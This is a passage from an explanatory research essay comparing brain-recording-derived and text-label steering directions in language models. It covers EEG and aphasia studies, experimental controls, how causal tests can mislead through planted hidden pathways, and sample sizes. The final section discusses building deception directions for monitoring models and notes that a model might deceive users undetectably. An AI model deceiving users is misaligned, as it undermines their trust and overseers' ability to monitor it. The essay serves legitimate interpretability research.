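An ordinary significance test gives this correlation a *p*-value of less than one in a billion. But when Radwan and colleagues replaced the valence axis with 1,000 random directions, about 6.5 per cent of them did at least as well (*p* ≈ 0.065), so the result misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. The discrepancy is probably due to the classifiers coming from two families. The more accurate family matches the axis well, and the other matches it weakly. With two clusters of points, any direction that one family matches better than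 the other produces a strong correlation, positive or negative.

Radwan and colleagues put more weight on a different correlation, based on how the features vary between examples of the same emotion (*r* = 0.738). Its ordinary *p*-value is tiny, but so was the first correlation's. The two sources are also not fully separate, because the classifiers learned the same nine emotion categories that the stories illustrate. Those shared categories alone would produce some resemblance.

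If the axis's match with the brain were informative, the axis might be useful for training. Radwan and colleagues tried 25 training recipes that pushed an EEG classifier's internal features towards the valence axis or a related target. None significantly improved accuracy, and 16 significantly reduced it. Some recipes differ only in how strongly they push the features, so they are not 25 distinct methods.

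This experiment trained EEG classifiers, not language models, so it doesn't show whether brain data could improve a language model or a direction inside one, which Xiao and colleagues tested. Radwan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the classifiers had already learned the valence contrast from the emotion labels, so pushing them further along it distorted features they were using and did not help with the variation within each emotion. Their best training method also gives the classifier a target for each emotion. Consistent with their explanation, replacing targets from a language model with random ones changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. When two sources agree closely, each may add little to the other.

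### Patients' transcripts and expert judges

Neurology can provide external evidence without brain recordings. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* takes its directions from transcripts of people with aphasia, a loss of language ability caused by brain injury or disease. People with Broca's aphasia tend to speak in short, ungrammatical fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

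The patients and a control group without aphasia had retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers ran each transcript through a language model as if the model had written it, and computed the difference of means between patients and controls. They added this direction to an undamaged model and asked two aphasia experts to classify what it wrote.

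At least one expert recognised the intended type in 58 per cent of answers, for both Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Requiring only one expert to recognise the type is a lenient test, but the two experts gave the same label 80 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when judges always agree, was 0.76.

The results are more informative on prompts that the researchers had not used to choose the steering layer and strength. At least one expert labelled 44 of the 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia as Broca-like, but only 13 of the 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one expert labelled 44 of the 77 Wernicke-steered answers as Wernicke-like, but only 9 of the 76 Broca-steered ones. The experts could therefore distinguish the effects of the two directions, even though the directions are only about 26 to 38 degrees apart. The valence study has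 no comparable result for EEG.

The experts also classified 77 of the steered answers as scrambled, meaning broken in a way that does not resemble human speech. A language model acting as judge agreed on only 23 of these, while a classifier trained on real transcripts and examples of scrambled output agreed on 51. This supports the premise of the grounding argument, that one language model may be a poor check on another. The remedy here was to have experts who know how patients speak read the output.

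The experts did not judge every use of the directions. In a separate experiment, the researchers disabled parts of the models' attention steps until the output sounded aphasic, then removed the matching aphasia direction to see whether normal speech would return. In 53 of 54 cases the output stopped matching the targeted type, but 52 of those answers were scrambled. Removing a random direction had the same effect in 50 or 51 cases. So even if adding a direction produces speech that experts recognise as aphasic, removing it may do hardly more than removing a random one.

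## What experiment would decide between the two sources?

The case for brain-derived directions rests on the claims that a language model uses them to produce its output, that brain recordings reveal directions that text labels miss, and that explanations built on recordings generalize better to new texts and models.

Each of these claims needs its own test, because any of them could be true without the others. Suppose a brain-derived direction for word frequency steers a model well, but a direction fitted to word counts steers it just as well. The model then uses the direction, but the recordings revealed nothing new. Recordings could also improve generalization without revealing anything new, by leading the regression to combine familiar text features in proportions that work for more kinds of text.

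### Fitting every target in every way

Andric's directions differed in both source and fitting method, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. A better experiment would fit each of six targets with the same methods:

- measured brain responses to each word, not responses predicted from text;
- text labels, such as log frequency;
- human ratings of the same words;
- simple text features, such as word length, position and part of speech;
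- recordings shifted in time, so that each word is paired with the response to other words;
- random noise.

Each target would give three directions: a ridge filter, the pattern computed from that filter, and the difference in means between the words with the highest and lowest values. That makes 18 directions for each property, layer and model.

A recording has hundreds of channels, which the researcher has to reduce to one value per word. One way is to train a decoder on half of the stories to predict the property from the channels, then use its predictions for the other half as the target. The shifted recordings and the noise need to go through the same step, because some of the hundreds of channels will follow the property by chance.

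Shifting a recording by a few minutes keeps its rhythms and slow drifts but breaks its link with both the words and the position in the story. A stricter control therefore pairs each story with the recording of a different story, lined up from the start, which keeps any response to elapsed time but not responses to particular words. The 60 stories that Wang and colleagues recorded would allow this.

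All the targets should cover the same words, so if a reader's recording covers 5,000 words, the text-label direction should be computed from those 5,000. Labels have no measurement noise, so one extra condition should add noise to the labels until the hidden states predict them as poorly as the brain signal. Without this condition, a poor result for the brain data might be due to scanner noise. A second run could use all the available labels, since it is a real advantage that labels are cheaper to collect.

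The choice of layer also matters, because the best layer varies between models. Raj (2026) found in *How Far Can You Steer?* that steering worked best 35 to 52 per cent of the way through three models, but 63 to 70 per cent of the way through Qwen 2.5 7B. The simplest solution is to test every direction at the same few depths and report the results for each depth.

### Matching the strength of the push

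Two vectors of equal length can have very different effects when added to a model's hidden states. Raj divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, so a vector of length 10 added to states of length 50 has a relative strength of 0.2. This ratio can be compared across layers and models, but it does not measure how much the added vector disturbs the output.

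Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match directions by their effect on unrelated text. They measure it with the KL divergence, which is larger the further the next-token probabilities move from their unsteered values. For small pushes it is roughly

KL ≈ ½ × (length of push)² × sensitivity

where the sensitivity is how strongly the probabilities respond to that direction. Luo and colleagues fix the divergence at about 0.1. A direction with a sensitivity of 0.02 reaches this at a length of 3.2, whereas one with a sensitivity of 0.0002 needs a length of 32.

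Neither kind of matching is fair to every direction. Equal length favours directions that strongly affect the output. Equal divergence can require a very large push along a filter that has little effect on later layers, which may take the hidden state far outside its normal range. The experiment should use equal relative length for the main comparison and repeat it at equal divergence. If the ranking changes between the two, it is too fragile to decide between the sources.

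### Random directions are not neutral

Andric's control was a single random direction, which had almost no effect, possibly by luck. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the rate of the target behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The probe's direction had much larger effects, but a direction with weaker effects might have been indistinguishable from a random one.

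Using more random directions allows stronger evidence, because the smallest possible *p*-value, reached when the real direction beats all *B* random ones, is 1/(*B* + 1). Luo and colleagues first drew 100 directions for each of three kinds of control. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible value was 3/101, or about 0.03, which could never meet their threshold of 0.01. They then used 320 directions of each kind.

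Shuffled labels are a stricter control, but they have a flaw when a difference of means comes from paired examples, because the shuffled direction still tends to line up partly with the real direction or its opposite. Shuffling reverses each pair at random before averaging. Suppose each difference has a length of 10, with 6 units along the average difference. Averaging after random reversals shrinks the total length and the part along the average in the same proportion, so the cosine between the shuffled and real directions is typically about 0.6 or −0.6, however many pairs there are.

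Luo and colleagues found this in Qwen3-14B with a direction against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real direction, and all four had a cosine above 0.8.

Averaging over many shuffled directions hides this, because positive and negative effects cancel. Raj's label-shuffled controls averaged close to zero across 109 interventions, so the real directions did better than a typical shuffle, but the average doesn't show how much the shuffles varied. In the brain experiment, researchers should report the cosine between each shuffled direction and the real one. If a direction from shifted recordings happens to be close to the real direction, its success is little evidence about whether the recordings mattered.

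### Properties with a known right answer

Word frequency is a poor property for testing whether a model uses a direction. Emneby and colleagues' measure of intervention faithfulness requires knowing what the model should write next after an intervention, and making the model treat "hammer" as a more common word doesn't determine that.

A better property to test would be whether a noun refers to a person or an object. Written Chinese has different characters for "he", "she" and "it", so the correct pronoun depends on this property. Researchers could copy the value along a direction from "nurse" to "hammer" and check whether the model's probability of writing "it" falls to the level it had for "nurse". The change should not affect unrelated predictions, such as where the hammer is in the story. The existing Chinese recordings include many nouns of both kinds, so this test needs no new volunteers,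 but it does need a model that is good at Chinese.

Removing the direction should then make the model worse at choosing pronouns. Ding and Zhang found that removing a direction can have a large effect even when pushing along it does not, so both tests are necessary.

### New texts and side effects

A direction found in stories may fail on other kinds of text. SteerScope, an existing suite from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), offers a way to measure this. It compares 23 methods on 15 measures, including how well a method works in other languages and how much it damages other abilities. It also includes a control direction, the difference of means between two random groups of examples.

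To measure transfer, they combine scores for the target concept, relevance and fluency, then divide the improvement in four other languages by the improvement in English. On Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means kept 46 per cent of its improvement, while an instruction in the prompt kept all of it. The score for the concept rose by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the other languages. The loss came from the rest of the answer, where relevance fell by 0.27 in English and by 0.61 in the other languages. A comparison that scored only the target concept would miss this loss.

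Hidden states differ between models, so a direction fitted in one model cannot be used directly in another. To test whether a source of directions works across models, researchers would refit all 18 directions in each model, using the same words and targets, and check whether the same source still performs better.

To limit side effects, Raj caps how much accuracy a model may lose on three benchmarks, picks the strongest push within that cap, and tests it on new questions without further adjustment. With a cap of one percentage point, 9 of 24 interventions kept their effect and preserved the model's abilities. With three points it was 40 of 55, and with five it was 43 of 56. Raj's procedure is stricter than SteerScope's transfer test, for which Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same English prompts on which they measured the method.

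Even the interventions chosen under the three-point limit harmed performance elsewhere. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by an average of 10 points, though most of the individual drops were too uncertain to confirm, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6 per cent. In free text, steering with the hallucination directions raised the hallucination score about equally whether they were added or subtracted, although the same directions had worked on multiple-choice questions. The experiment should therefore also test brain-derived and text-label directions on tasks that were not used to choose the steering strength.

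Prompting may control a model better than directions from either source. Yang and colleagues found no activation method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a prompt without causing more side effects overall. But a prompt does not explain what happens inside the model, so this result matters more for the practical use of directions than for their value as explanations.

### How a causal test can mislead

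An intervention can produce the right answer through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Suppose a layer computes two numbers. The first is 1 for people and −1 for objects, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second is 0 in every normal sentence, but raising it would make the model write "she". Neither number explains the model's usual choice of pronoun.

Now we copy the value along the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a person, (1, 0), to an object, (−1, 0). The values are 0.71 and −0.71, so we add 1.41 times the direction, or (1, 1), to the object. The result is (0, 1), and the model writes "she". The output changed because of the second number, even though people and objects differ in the first.

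Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such directions in real models. One direction in a layer of GPT-2 reduced the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence by 46.7 per cent. The reduction fell to 13.5 per cent when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect any later computation. Replacing all of that layer's internal numbers slightly increased the preference.

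They ran the same three tests on a direction in the hidden states after layer 8 and found reductions of 140.7, 127.5 and 123.6 per cent. A reduction above 100 per cent means the preference reverses. They argue that hidden states are less prone to the illusion because everything the model has computed for a token passes through them. That is reassuring for Andric's kind of steering, but researchers should still run the checks.

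A related problem is that interventions create hidden states that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If natural states lie within a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. They found that several common methods, including differences of means, produce such unnatural states. An unnatural state is harmless if the change does not affect later layers, but it can also trigger computations that normal text does not.

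Distance from natural states does not reliably separate the two cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models. These pathways did nothing on the normal test prompts, and because they were planted, Liu and Chen knew which interventions succeeded by using them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", the interventions that relied on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were.

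The planted pathways were a particular problem for distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until the model's output is correct. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with the more easily detected kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes in the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Ridge regression and differences of means do not optimise the output, so they have less opportunity to exploit hidden pathways. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of the successes of standard interventions showed signs of a hidden pathway. But Liu and Chen's detector caught at most 2.6 per cent of planted pathways in which every neuron stayed within its normal range, so such pathways could be more common than the 0.8 per cent figure suggests.

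Allowing nonlinear representations would weaken the causal test further. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network to any algorithm. With such maps, they achieved a perfect score on a name-completion task using language models with random weights. The comparison should therefore use single directions, or small sets of them. It should also include a randomly initialised model, because a method that appears to find the right mechanism there is faulty.

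### What would refute each claim

The claim that recordings reveal something new needs one more step. The researcher would first use the text labels, ratings and simple features to predict the brain response to each word, then subtract the prediction. Ridge weights are linear in their target, so with the same words and penalty the brain-derived direction splits exactly into two parts:

*w*(response) = *w*(predicted part) + *w*(remainder)

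Steering with the remainder alone shows whether the recordings added anything the other sources did not. The same split works for patterns, because converting a filter into a pattern is also linear.

| Target | The model uses brain-derived directions | Recordings reveal what text labels miss | Recordings improve generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured responses | Output changes as expected | The remainder also changes the output as expected | Most of the effect survives on new texts |
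| Text labels | Any result | Cannot reproduce the remainder's effect | Less of the effect survives |
| Human ratings | Any result | Cannot reproduce the remainder's effect | Less of the effect survives |
| Simple text features | Any result | Cannot reproduce the remainder's effect | Less of the effect survives |
| Shifted recordings | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | No advantage over text labels |
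| Noise | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | No advantage over text labels |
| **Refuting result** | Measured responses do no better than shifted recordings | The remainder does no better than shifted recordings | No more of the effect survives than with text labels |

These comparisons should use the same fitting method for both sources. If differences of means beat ridge filters regardless of the target, the fitting method explains Andric's ranking better than the source of the directions does.

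A successful remainder would not prove that text labels could never replace the recordings, because no experiment can rule out every possible label. The volunteers were responding to text, so a researcher could look at the words with the highest remainder scores, guess what they have in common, and label new words accordingly. If a direction from those labels worked equally well, the recordings would still have been useful as a source of ideas.

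### How many prompts?

For two independent groups of *n* prompts each, the standard error of Cohen's *d* is approximately

√(2/*n* + *d*²/4*n*)

With 50 prompts per group and Andric's effect of 0.92, the standard error is √(0.040 + 0.004), or 0.21, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.3. The difference of means had an effect of 1.67, with a standard error of 0.23. The two effects differ by 0.75, with a standard error of 0.31, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

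To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.5 between two directions with effects of this size, a researcher needs about 140 prompts per group, and a gap of 0.2 requires about 860. Refuting a claim also requires the larger sample, because a non-significant result from 50 prompts would not rule out a substantial advantage. With 860 prompts, and a positive and a negative push for each of the 18 directions, the experiment needs about 31,000 texts per property and layer, which is manageable for a small model. Using the same prompts for every direction usually reduces the number required.

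Generating more texts from each prompt helps less than the number of texts suggests. If three of Andric's seven strengths were positive, four texts per prompt at each strength would give 600 texts in the positive group. Treating them as independent would shrink the standard error to 0.06, but the real error would probably be larger because the texts come from only 50 prompts, and texts from the same prompt tend to be alike.

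The choice of volunteers adds uncertainty, as the choice of prompts does, because a different set of volunteers would give a different brain-derived direction. Researchers can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 12 volunteers with replacement from the original 12, refitting the direction each time, and measuring how much its effect varies. An experiment with thousands of prompts but only 12 volunteers could measure the effect of one direction very precisely and still reveal little about brain data in general.

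### The cheapest tests first

Several of these tests need only public recordings and some computing time, so it makes sense to run them in order of cost.

1. Rebuild Andric's word atlas from noise, several hundred times, and steer with the resulting frequency axes. If the noise axes steer as well as the original, Andric's result is no evidence for brain data.
2. Refit Andric's text probe with the same words and penalty as the adapter, and convert both filters into patterns. This would show how much of the gap between them came from the fitting.
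3. Replace the predicted responses in the atlas with measured ones, and run all 18 combinations on the existing recordings. Include the pronoun test and the remainder.
4. Run the directions that survive through SteerScope, whose code is public, and then on several models.
5. Record new volunteers, with sentences chosen to separate properties that usually occur together.

New recordings are the most expensive step, and they would be hard to justify if measured responses did no better than shifted ones in the third test. That result would not rule out brain data, because better recordings might contain a stronger signal, but anyone who thinks they do would then need to provide evidence.

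### Which properties are worth the effort?

Word frequency is useful for checking the method, but its labels are exact, so brain data have little to add. The pronoun test has a known answer and is a good way to test whether models use brain-derived directions. It is less useful for showing that recordings reveal something new, since anyone can label nouns as people or objects.

Emotion is a better test of that claim because its labels depend on judgement and recordings already exist. For example, volunteers could read stories that separate desperation from urgency. The experiment would also need ratings of the same stories, because in Radwan and colleagues' data the EEG appeared to add nothing beyond the ratings.

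Deception would matter more to people who want to monitor language models, but it is much harder to test. Recordings of people listening to stories may show how they react when a character lies, but not what happens when they lie themselves. In laboratory studies of lying, researchers often tell volunteers when to lie, for instance about which playing card they hold, so the volunteers know they are following instructions. They also usually give very short answers, which leaves little language to match with a model's hidden states.

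A usable dataset would contain brain recordings of people choosing whether to mislead someone, in full sentences, about facts the researcher knows. It would also need honest statements that are as difficult to produce as the lies, since lying often takes more effort and a recording may mostly reflect that effort. Even then, a language model might deceive a user without anything resembling human effort or anxiety, and a direction based on those responses could miss the deception. Researchers would still have to test the direction on cases where they have independently established that the model was deceiving someone.
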